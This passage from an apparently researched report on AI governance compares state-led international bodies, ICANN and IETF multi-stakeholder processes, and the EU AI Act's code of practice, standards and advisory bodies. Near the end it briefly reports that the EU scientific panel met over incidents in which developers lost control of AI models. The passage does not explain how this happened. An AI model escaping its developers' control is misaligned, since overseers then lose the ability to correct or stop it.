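| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The UN's aviation agency, ICAO; the nuclear agency, IAEA; the Financial Action Task Force | Possibly as full members; industry groups could help with monitoring |
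| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine partnership | Companies supply the technology; local firms and charities help to adapt it |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Experts from companies and civil society do research; developers give access to models |

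Only the commission would be strictly intergovernmental. Ho and colleagues say the governance organisation could be intergovernmental or multi-stakeholder, and they describe the collaborative as a public-private partnership. The paper therefore supports a leading role for states in some functions, but gives little support for states doing everything alone.

A state-led system would rely mainly on the governance organisation, which might work like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO sets standards and checks whether national regulators apply them, and countries can refuse flights from those that fall short. An AI organisation could check governments in the same way, while each government checked the developers on its own territory. Members could refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate, or make access to computing power conditional on joining. Private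 bodies can write the standards for such a system, but they cannot impose import restrictions.

Monitoring could rely on countries' own reports, as under the Paris climate agreement, or on inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that agreement becomes harder as inspection becomes more intrusive, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where negotiations on verification failed. They also worry that international standard-setting is too slow to keep up with AI, because a model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next.

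The commission faces a different problem because research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023 compared with the 14,000 scientific papers that the IPCC's assessment drew on. The IPCC also shows how states and experts can share control of a text. Governments review the key documents line by line, but any change they propose must be consistent with the scientists' underlying report. The UN's new scientific panel on AI now does much of what Ho and colleagues intended a commission to do.

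Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might accept stricter rules in return for membership of the collaborative, which would give them access to AI. But a general-purpose model capable enough to attract members may also be dangerous to spread. The safety project would have a different problem with access, because some research requires a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers guard these closely, since anyone who copied them would have the model.

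### OpenAI's proposal for a global body

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member. He compared it to the IAEA, which sets nuclear safety standards and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. He suggested that one way to build it would be to connect CAISI with the AI safety institutes other countries were creating. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) also reports that White House officials had already indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

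A network of institutes would be much easier to set up than an IAEA-style agency, but much weaker. Its members could agree on test methods and accept one another's results, roughly as OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, enter nuclear sites under agreements that states have signed, usually because a treaty requires them to. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should the UN govern global AI?* that building such a body took decades. SiliconANGLE adds that inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. Ho and colleagues are more hopeful, because large training runs need so much computing power that they may be hard to hide.

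OpenAI has not been consistent about who should belong to an international AI body. *Keeping America out in front on AI*, an OpenAI paper, refers to cooperation among "democracies and like-minded nations", which seems to exclude China. But in July, when Altman described in more detail the forum he had called for at Évian, he cited the IAEA as evidence that rivals can govern a dangerous technology together. The United States would lead the forum, and governments, independent experts and others would take part. It would make AI available to countries and companies that followed its rules, much as Ho and colleagues' collaborative would.

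In September, OpenAI asked Washington to develop global technical standards with other countries, including standards for AI that improves itself. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define them. A day later, an OpenAI executive was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States and China working together and saw communication as a starting place, according to Capelouto's *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China* (2026).

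### Who decides in existing AI talks

States already lead most international work on AI, even where the organisers call it multi-stakeholder. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined negotiations up to mid-2025, using public documents, his own attendance at meetings and some anonymous interviews. He found that non-state groups usually take part in the early consultations, while governments choose the agenda, negotiate the text and control how their countries carry it out.

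Experts, companies and civil society groups contributed to the preparatory work on the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. At the most sensitive stage, however, states excluded observers from the negotiations because the United States did not want to reveal countries' positions. The first summit on military AI, in The Hague in 2023, drew more than 2,000 delegates, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the final commitment before they arrived.

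UN bodies have worked in much the same way. An expert group wrote the first draft of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and governments then negotiated the final version. For the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, officials discussed AI and other themes with companies and outside experts, but kept these consultations separate from the negotiations. During the negotiations, outsiders received updates and could comment on drafts. The G77 group of developing countries and China had insisted on a state-led process.

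Natorski describes who makes the decisions, not who should make them. He also does not measure how much companies shape what governments want before the talks begin, which he names as a subject for further research. His cases also show that state control does not guarantee strong rules or good management. Most of the commitments he studied are not legally binding. The Global Partnership on AI, a body launched by governments in 2020, suffered from French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. In 2024 its members decided to integrate it more closely with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

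### Expertise and rivalry

A state-led body would need developers to share what they know about their own models, because governments often lack that knowledge. Kerry and colleagues conclude that governments cannot understand the risks or put shared principles into practice without the companies that build and use AI.

Supporters of state leadership can reply that companies can give advice without having a vote. At ICANN, governments have the advisory role, and the Board makes the decisions but must explain itself when it rejects their advice. A state-led AI body could invite companies and civil society to comment on a draft safety test, then publish their comments and the reasons for its decision. Unlike a purely voluntary body, it could also rely on member governments to compel a developer to hand over evidence that the advisers had left out. Officials would still need enough expertise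 of their own to know what to ask for, and offices such as CAISI are one way to build it.

The influence of the advice would depend on the consultation procedure. In CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025*, Kleinwächter criticised the consultations on the Global Digital Compact because participants got two-minute speaking slots and no procedure determined what negotiators would do with their comments. Advice gathered this way would add little expertise.

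However, better advice would not make rival states agree. At the UN Security Council, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, as Kleinwächter reports in CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2026*. China supports the UN's work on AI but has also built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai. It had 38 members by the end of August 2026, none of them Western, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). A US-led grouping called Pax Silica had 25 members. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) titled their Brookings commentary on that summer's diplomacy *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

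Such disagreements can last for years. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution that only invited countries to finish preparing for possible negotiations. Six voted against it, including the United States, Russia and North Korea. Despite their rivalry, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026, shortly before OpenAI published its proposals for global standards.

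Giving companies the votes would not remove this problem, because they must still obey the governments of the countries where they operate. Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of states could deal with urgent risks first, but they warn that this may make it harder to bring in other countries later. If the group left out either the United States or China, some of the world's leading developers would be outside its rules.

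## The case that open processes favour powerful participants

Some critics, including several from inside the internet's institutions, think the multi-stakeholder model falls short even for the internet. They say that anyone may take part, but the people who can afford to keep doing so mostly work for companies with money at stake.

### What it costs to take part

The ICANN group that reviewed the rules for new top-level domains met 213 times over about five years. A company that sells domain names can make attendance part of someone's job, because a single rule may affect its income for years. The same rule might cost a charity with a website a few dollars a year. It would be sensible for the charity not to attend, even if all charities together stood to lose more than the company would gain. An open meeting can therefore fill up with people from the industry. Jouris (2023), writing on a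 mailing list for ICANN's individual users, complained that some groups could "flood nominally neutral working groups with their employees".

Slow procedures add to the burden of participating. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, found that the median time from first draft to publication of an IETF document rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. Anyone who wants to defend a point until publication may have to follow the drafts for more than three years.

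Distance also affects who takes part. According to CADE, a civil society project, Africans made up 44 per cent of participants at the 2022 IGF in Ethiopia but 8 per cent at the 2023 IGF in Japan. ICANN (2026) counted 212 people from Africa at its June meeting in Seville, more than half of them online. That was 381 fewer than at its last meeting in Africa. Remote access clearly helps, and the IETF waives its fee for some remote participants. Nearly 40 per cent of its published standards have authors who never attended a meeting in person, according to Digital Watch's *Networking Session #138 IAB Tech & Policy*.

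Newcomers must also learn the subject and the habits of the group. The IETF's 2025 community survey asked participants whether they would recommend taking part. The share of enthusiasts minus the share of critics was 42 per cent among regular participants and minus 2.9 per cent among new ones.

### Who turns up and who pays

In the same survey, 53.3 per cent of IETF participants came from business and 22.2 per cent from universities. Civil society accounted for 9.2 per cent and government for 8.3 per cent.

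Authorship is a better measure of who shapes the standards, because authors write the text that everyone else comments on. McQuistin and colleagues found that the ten most common employers accounted for 25.6 per cent of authors in 2001 and 35.4 per cent in 2020. About 12 per cent of authors in 2020 worked for the network equipment maker Cisco. But authorship became less concentrated in North America, whose share fell from 75 to 44 per cent as more Europeans and Asians took part. Africa and South America still had only about half a per cent each. In *Mapping the Gap*, Attoumani Mohamed (2025) attributes Africa's low figure to travel costs, visas and language.

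Concentration at the IETF may have stopped growing. In *Two decades of IETF affiliations*, Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) followed 73,764 people from 2001 to 2023 and found that the range of organisations widened at first, then held steady or narrowed, depending on the measure.

Opening groups to everyone does seem to spread participation somewhat more evenly among organisations. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) compared groups at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for web pages, using the Gini index. The index is 0 if every organisation sends the same number of people and close to 1 if one organisation sends nearly everybody. It was 0.68 in groups restricted to the consortium's members and 0.44 in groups open to all. The two kinds of group do different work, so openness may not explain the whole gap.

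ICANN publishes attendance by region, but its meeting reports do not break it down by stakeholder group. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, once classified 75 of the more active participants in ICANN's working groups, excluding staff. Industry and the technical community made up 57.3 per cent of them, civil society 25.3 per cent, and governments 1.3 per cent, or one person.

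Funding is more lopsided. ICANN received about 95 per cent of its funding in the year to June 2025 from registries, which run top-level domains, and registrars, which sell names in them (ICANN, 2025). BTW Media's *ICANN's Budget Dependence on Domain Names* puts their share at 98.1 per cent in the budget that began in July 2026, or $162.0 million of $165.1 million. Contracts oblige these companies to pay, but ICANN negotiates those contracts with them, and its income rises and falls with their sales.

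### Whether attendance becomes influence

The IETF decides by rough consensus, so the number of people on each side should matter less there than elsewhere. In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues tested how far influence depends on who people are and whom they work for. They used 2.1 million emails from 2000 to 2019 to map who replied to whom, and ranked participants by how much they connected other participants. The top tenth sent 43.75 per cent of the emails. The working group chairs, who judge consensus, came largely from the established core, as 87.5 per cent of them were already in the top fifth the year before they became chairs.

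Working groups adopt only about a fifth of drafts. Khare and colleagues found that drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper were more likely to be adopted, and those with an author from China Mobile less likely. Huawei employed more of the leading authors than any company except Cisco but did not have a significant effect, so sending many people does not seem to be enough to get drafts adopted. Experienced Cisco engineers may also write better drafts, and employers alone predicted adoption poorly. The network of participants has also become less dependent on its core. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5 per cent of participants cut the main connected group by more than half, while by 2015–2019 the same reduction required removing about 15 per cent.

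The banks and data-centre operators that lost the dispute over TLS 1.3 are a counterexample, because they had money and a strong commercial interest. However, the browser makers that opposed them were at least as rich.

Submitting written comments is cheaper than attending meetings, but it may achieve little. In *Public Participation in ICANN*, Palfrey, Chen and colleagues reviewed about 100,000 postings from ICANN's early years and found that opinion for or against a proposal did not correlate strongly with the Board's decision.

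Erika Mann, a member of the GNSO council, argued in Digital Watch's *Inclusion and legitimacy in multistakeholderism at ICANN* that the domain industry ought to be prominent at ICANN because ICANN has a narrow mission and the industry has a direct interest in it. That argument is reasonable for a body that coordinates names, but much less convincing for one that sets safety tests for AI, where the people with most to lose may have no business interest at all. Those people would also find it harder to take part than a charity does at ICANN, because they would need expertise in machine learning and access to models that the developers control. Critics have already complained about industry's influence over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and civil society members have left the Partnership on AI, a mixed body founded by technology companies.

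Paying people to attend would reduce the imbalance but would not make the participants representative. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) note in *Democratising AI* that people in participatory processes usually select themselves, so the results have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. They describe an alternative in which organisers choose a representative group by lot and give it access to experts, as in a citizens' assembly. This removes the advantage of sending more staff, though someone must still choose the experts and the question.

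### Huston's case that the model may be ending

Geoff Huston, chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, argues in *Internet Governance* (2025) that the multi-stakeholder model has lost its political protector and much of its moral case.

In the late 1990s, the United States led a coalition of friendly governments that kept internet names and addresses out of the ITU, where states would have controlled them. It went on defending the arrangement abroad until leaks about American surveillance made doing so too damaging diplomatically. It gave up its role in the IANA functions in 2016 and, in Huston's view, largely disengaged. Country registries from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom formed a coalition in 2024 to defend the model. Huston wishes them well but doubts that they can replace the United States.

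The moral case for leaving the internet to private initiative was that it would spread prosperity. Huston instead sees six companies with a combined market value of about $12 trillion, an insecure network and a persistent gap between rich and poor countries. He compares this with AT&T, which in the early twentieth century promised to act in the public interest in return for a telephone monopoly and, he says, kept its word for barely a decade. He argues that a company will not act against its shareholders' interests for long unless a regulator can punish it. Governments have drawn the same conclusion and want control over the digital services they depend on, especially now that American trade policy has become erratic. He expects most countries to turn to the UN and the World Trade Organization while the United States acts alone.

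At WSIS+20, the first big test of his argument after he wrote, governments reaffirmed the multi-stakeholder model. That counts against his argument, but reaffirming the model required little of them, and many are still tightening national control.

Huston's argument about the companies has a bigger weakness, which is that ICANN and the IETF never had power over online advertising, app stores or mergers. He partly concedes this when he asks whether the failure belongs to internet governance or to ordinary public regulation of markets. It seems to belong more to market regulation, because governments in the United States and Europe did have that power. Even so, his point about restraint applies to AI. Open meetings about technical standards did nothing to limit the companies that grew rich by using those standards.

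### Mueller's case that the label is wrong

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks people have misunderstood what its founders built. In a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), he points out that nobody used the word "multistakeholder" when the IETF, the regional address registries and ICANN were forming, and that people often said "privatization". IETF participants spoke for themselves, not for stakeholder groups. The Clinton administration's 1997 plan for electronic commerce proposed that a global internet community govern the domain name system through private contracts.

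According to Mueller, the word "multi-stakeholder" came from UN summits, and internet institutions adopted it between 2002 and 2005 to defend themselves at the World Summit on the Information Society. It appealed to governments and campaigners used to UN language, and it let the internet community avoid saying openly that it wanted to reduce the power of states. He thinks the drawback was that the community welcomed a definition that gave states the superior role in public policy. At ICANN, however, non-state groups were making public policy for domain names, with governments as advisers.

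If the multi-stakeholder model means broad participation, an AI summit can adopt it by inviting more people, but Mueller objects that any organisation can do that and still keep every decision for itself. Adopting it as self-government by a non-state community would require the founders to hand over real authority for a defined task and states to agree to leave that task alone. Domain names were a new resource that almost no government already controlled, yet ICANN still took from 1998 to 2016 to become independent. AI lacks that advantage because governments already want authority over it for national security reasons. Mueller finds it "truly laughable" to imagine all the interests in AI agreeing on one institution.

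Copying self-government has another problem. The engineers who wrote the early internet standards ran networks themselves and had to live with the results. If frontier AI developers governed themselves, a handful of companies would make rules whose failures would mostly harm other people. Adding civil society and governments would correct that, but the result would no longer be the model Mueller describes.

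He does not want states to take over the existing bodies. He says ICANN has ugly and inefficient aspects, but "all the known alternatives seem worse". He also accepts that few people have the time, money and knowledge to follow every controversy, so he wants institutions to define their scope and share out power explicitly instead of inviting everyone to take part equally.

### The .africa domain

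In 2012, two organisations applied to ICANN to run the .africa domain. DotConnectAfrica (DCA) was founded by Sophia Bekele, and ZA Central Registry was a South African non-profit that the African Union Commission had chosen. ICANN's rules required support from at least 60 per cent of the continent's governments. In April 2013, ICANN's governmental committee advised against DCA's application, and a committee of the Board rejected the application in June.

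DCA challenged the decision through the Independent Review Process. In May 2014 the panel ordered ICANN to stop taking steps to give the domain to DCA's rival while the case was open. In July 2015 the panel found that the Board had breached ICANN's Articles and Bylaws. The governments had given no reasons for their objection, and the panel would have expected the Board to investigate before acting on it. The panel recommended that ICANN resume its evaluation of DCA's application. It did not award DCA the domain, and it left several of DCA's other complaints undecided.

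ICANN resumed the evaluation, and DCA failed because it could not show enough government support. DCA had already sued in California in January 2016. A federal judge temporarily blocked ICANN from handing over the domain, but the case returned to a state court, which refused to block the transfer. ZA Central Registry got .africa in February 2017. DCA had told the review panel that it could not sue, because applicants had to waive that right. The state court held that DCA could not now argue the opposite, and an appeal court upheld this in 2021.

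Bekele gives her side in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. The panel's declaration supports her claim that the Board broke its own rules, and the court record confirms why the lawsuit ended. But she omits the second evaluation, and this omission makes the panel's remedy look weaker than it was. She also alleges misconduct by ICANN staff and says ICANN advised the African Union to oppose DCA through the governmental committee. The courts never tried the misconduct claims, so her account of them remains one party's version.

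### The sale of .org

The Public Interest Registry, which belongs to the non-profit Internet Society, runs .org, a domain used by charities and campaign groups. In June 2019 ICANN was about to remove the limit on how fast the registry could raise prices. A trade group of domain investors organised a large number of objections, and only six people wrote in favour of flexible pricing, according to CircleID's *Responding to the Case for Regulatory Capture of ICANN* (2019). ICANN removed the limit despite the objections.

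That November, the Internet Society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The society said the money would give it a secure endowment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Girl Scouts of the USA, the Wikimedia Foundation and many other non-profits objected that an owner with investors to satisfy might raise prices or give in to demands for censorship. Suspicion grew because Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising Ethos.

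The objectors had no vote. ICANN could block the deal because the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN asked for more information and extended its deadline several times. Ethos offered to limit price rises and create a council to protect users. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises non-profits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse. The Board refused on 30 April, citing the change from a non-profit to a company with duties to investors and the $360 million of debt involved.

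The Internet Society kept the registry, but the price limit did not return. The non-profits won once they had organised, attracted the press and gained a powerful official as an ally. The earlier objections to the pricing change had no such ally and failed. It is hard to tell how much the attorney general's letter mattered, since the Board had other reasons to refuse the sale.

### What reviews can put right

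Defenders of ICANN can fairly say that its procedures worked in both disputes. A panel made the Board reopen a decision it had taken at governments' request, and the Board stopped a billion-dollar sale by one of the internet's best-connected organisations.

The wider record is less reassuring, because complaining can be expensive and winning may change little. Outsiders have brought more than a dozen cases to the Independent Review Process since the 2012 application round, and Bekele says they cost millions of dollars in legal fees. Dot Registry, which wanted .INC, .LLC and .LLP, won its case and $235,000 in costs but not the domains. Namecheap won on transparency, but Bekele says the contracts it had challenged stayed the same.

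ICANN also undergoes regular performance reviews. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* reports that in 2026 the Board paused its duty to start some of them while a community group works on reforms. One reason was the community's workload. The effort of taking part therefore limits the checks on ICANN as well as its policymaking.

A government-only body would probably have rejected DCA too, because African governments had chosen its rival, ZA Central Registry. It might have done so in 2013 without giving reasons, and the rival would have had the domain four years sooner. The result for .org is harder to guess. Non-profits would have had to persuade their own ministries, which had little reason to make the sale a priority, although public officials can take their side, as California's attorney general did.

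Much would depend on the kind of government body. People can usually challenge a national regulator in court, but intergovernmental organisations generally have legal immunity. ICANN is a private body, but it required DCA to waive its right to sue when it applied, so ICANN had by contract much of the protection that an intergovernmental organisation gets by treaty.

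## The European Union: public rules with stakeholder input

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, politicians decide what AI developers must do, while companies, researchers and campaigners help work out how. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, wrote the duties into the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asks outsiders for technical detail and decides whether the result is good enough.

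The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, writing many of its product laws as short lists of essential requirements and leaving the engineering to standards bodies. Its law on lifts, for example, requires a device that stops the car from falling freely, and a European standard describes devices that will do so. The AI Act applies the same method to software that ranks job applicants and, with some changes, to frontier models. At a time of American pressure over EU digital law, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asserted the EU's authority over its own rules: "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations", as quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*.

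### Why the EU treats the internet differently

The EU takes a very different position on the internet's names and addresses. In February 2014 the Commission backed multi-stakeholder governance in a policy paper and asked for a timetable to make ICANN and the IANA functions more international. EU governments supported the same model at WSIS+20.

The Commission came close to breaking with this position in 2020, when it proposed a cybersecurity law that covered the root name servers, the computers that answer queries about the root zone. Internet organisations objected that other governments might then regulate the same servers, and the law adopted in 2022 exempts root name servers. It does cover the companies that run top-level domains and other domain name services in Europe.

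ICANN also has to adapt to EU law in other areas. Its contracts used to require companies that sell domain names to publish each registrant's name and address. In May 2018, eight days before the EU's data protection regulation took effect, ICANN's Board changed the rule so that companies could hide most of those details. For the EU's own top-level domain, .eu, legislators wrote the rules, the Commission chooses the registry, and a multi-stakeholder group advises the Commission. The AI Act is much closer to the arrangement for .eu than to the one for the root zone.

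The difference seems to come from what each set of rules is for. The whole world shares one root zone, while an AI system sold in Europe is a product in the EU's own market. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act, restates that the Act's aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. EU institutions treat such protection as a job for legislators, presumably because voters can remove a legislator but not a standards committee. This argument works well for a hiring tool used in Lyon but less well for a frontier model, which can do damage in Europe before anyone has offered it for sale there. EU officials are also seeking an international agreement.

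### Writing the code of practice

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. It leaves the details of what counts as an adequate risk assessment to a code of practice.

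The Act promises most outsiders very little role in drafting the code of practice. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, "may invite" developers and national authorities to participate, while civil society groups, academics and others "may support the process". In practice, the AI Office issued an open call in the summer of 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting that September. More than 1,000 eventually took part, including copyright holders, small businesses and AI safety researchers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

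Thirteen independent experts, rather than the participants, wrote the text. The AI Office appointed them to lead four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards. The experts published a draft, took comments in writing and at meetings, and then revised it as they thought best. Nobody voted, and unlike the chair of an IETF working group, the experts did not have to show rough consensus.

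The code of practice went through three drafts in four months. The first came out in November 2024 and the second on 19 December, with comments due by mid-January, so small organisations had to find someone to review it over Christmas. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was published on 11 March, and participants had until 30 March to comment. The process was far quicker than ICANN's review of its rules for new domains, but the short deadlines favoured organisations with lawyers who could drop other work.

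The most disputed change concerned the risks developers must look for. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks that developers could consider, and kept four compulsory: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing threats to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary.

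The final text partly reversed these changes. It keeps the four risks that developers must assess, but also requires them to consider whether their models could threaten public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale, and to assess any such risk they identify. Copyright holders gained less, as the code only encourages developers to publish a summary of their copyright policies.

The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect, as Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. There was no fourth draft, so most participants saw the last changes too late to comment on them.

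Developers had a good reason to take part, because the Commission could write binding common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. The IETF's process has no such backstop, since no authority is set to legislate if its engineers fail to agree.

### Who signed and what a signature does

By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, the leading French developer. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

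Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either, although the Act applies to any model they put on the EU market.

The safety chapter has the most demanding requirements. A developer that signs it must write down in advance how much risk it will accept, test its model against that limit, and give the AI Office a report on the results by the time it releases the model. If the model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the developer must tell the AI Office within two days.

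The law firm Paul Weiss points out that signing the code creates no new legal duties, because the Act binds a company whether or not it signs. A signatory can prove compliance more simply, because the AI Office can check whether it follows the code instead of assessing a method the company devised. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. Participation therefore narrowed once the text was finished, from more than 1,000 stakeholders to the companies that signed.

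The 2026 amending regulation describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and providing no presumption of conformity, so the Commission could still find that a company which followed the code had broken the Act. This would be awkward, since the Commission has declared the code adequate. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU. The Commission now judges whether a code is adequate after taking "utmost account" of the views of the AI Board, which represents the member states and used to share the decision. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

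### How CEN and CENELEC write standards

For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the EU relies on harmonised standards, which have more legal force than the code. The high-risk category includes AI for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI in products such as medical devices. It covers an advanced model only when someone builds the model into such a system. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so a regulator who believes its system breaks the law has to prove it. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and those standards could eventually replace the code.

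Two private associations in Brussels, CEN and CENELEC, write most of these standards. CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and CEN covers most other subjects. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked them for AI standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee called JTC 21 took on the work, with Danish Standards as its secretariat.

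Someone at a software company who wants to influence a standard would normally join the committee of her national standards body, which can send her to the European working group that writes the text. Each national body opens the group's draft to public comment and votes on it. The group then revises the draft, and a second vote normally follows. Larger countries' votes count for more. The Commission then checks the standard against its original request. The presumption of conformity begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

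Companies have no votes of their own in this process, but their staff do much of the drafting, since employers usually pay for the experts' time. European associations representing consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment receive EU funding to attend and comment, but they cannot vote either. The national bodies thus have a formal control that no government has at the IETF. The system is also less open, since anyone can read an IETF standard for free, while national bodies sell theirs. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards free of charge, on the grounds that such standards form part of EU law.

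CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the AI standards, partly because standards bodies know how to specify when a machine is too hot to touch but had little experience of specifying when a hiring tool treats women unfairly. The committee could not simply adopt existing international AI standards, because those dealt mainly with risks to the organisation using the system, while the Act addresses risks to other people. Experts from many countries also had to agree, and legislators were still changing the Act when the work began.

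In October 2025 the two associations agreed to skip the second vote on the most delayed drafts if the first vote was favourable. This saves months but removes one chance for objectors to stop a weak text. If the standards bodies fail altogether, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" instead.

### The Digital Omnibus

Companies were going to face the high-risk duties in August 2026 without the standards that explained how to meet them, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the first version, the duties would have started only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, or on a final date if that never happened. This would have given private standards committees considerable influence over when a public law took effect. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

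The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems such as recruitment tools. For AI built into regulated products, the delay was 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Standards were one reason for the change, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Another reason, given in the regulation itself, was that member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities. Countries had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

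The Omnibus made other parts of the law stricter. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. But companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

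The delay seems to be more than a concession to industry, because enforcing an undefined duty would mostly produce paperwork and lawsuits. Still, the people whose job applications these systems screen must wait another 16 months for protection. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says that longer timetables may be sensible but leave citizens less protected during a critical period.

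### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

The Act also created two permanent advisory bodies, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. The forum lets interested groups comment on how the Commission applies the Act, and the panel provides technical expertise on general-purpose models. The table draws on *The Advisory Forum* (2026) and *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), both from artificialintelligenceact.eu.

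| | Advisory forum | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 174, balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests | 60 experts with no conflict of interest, at least 80 per cent from the EU and associated countries |
| Permanent members | The EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity; CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms standards body ETSI | None |
| Advice | Opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them | Advice to the AI Office on risks, tests and which models pose systemic risk |
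| Formal rights | The Commission must consult it when preparing requests for standards and common specifications | A simple majority can issue an alert about a model; one third of members can ask the Commission to demand a developer's documents |
| Commission's discretion | It does not have to follow the advice | It decides how to respond to an alert and can refuse a request for documents |

Applications to join the forum closed in September 2025, but seven months later civil society groups and researchers were still asking who had been chosen, according to Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* (2026). The Commission received more than 700 applications and announced the members in June 2026. It had sent CEN and CENELEC the main request for AI standards long before then, so the forum had no say in that request.

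The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November the forum elected two co-chairs, one from a digital rights organisation and one from an AI company. The forum also adopted its rules of procedure, and members discussed whether to advise on AI companions or AI agents, two topics the AI Office had chosen. This puts the forum in a weaker position than ICANN's governmental committee, which chooses its own subjects.

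The scientific panel has more power, because it can act without being asked. If it issues an alert, the Commission can demand information from a developer, test the model and require changes, but it does not have to do any of these. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Its members serve as individuals, and most work in universities. Bengio and at least three others who led the drafting of the code now sit on the panel. They know the code better than almost anyone, but an outsider might notice its flaws sooner.

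### Enforcement since August 2026

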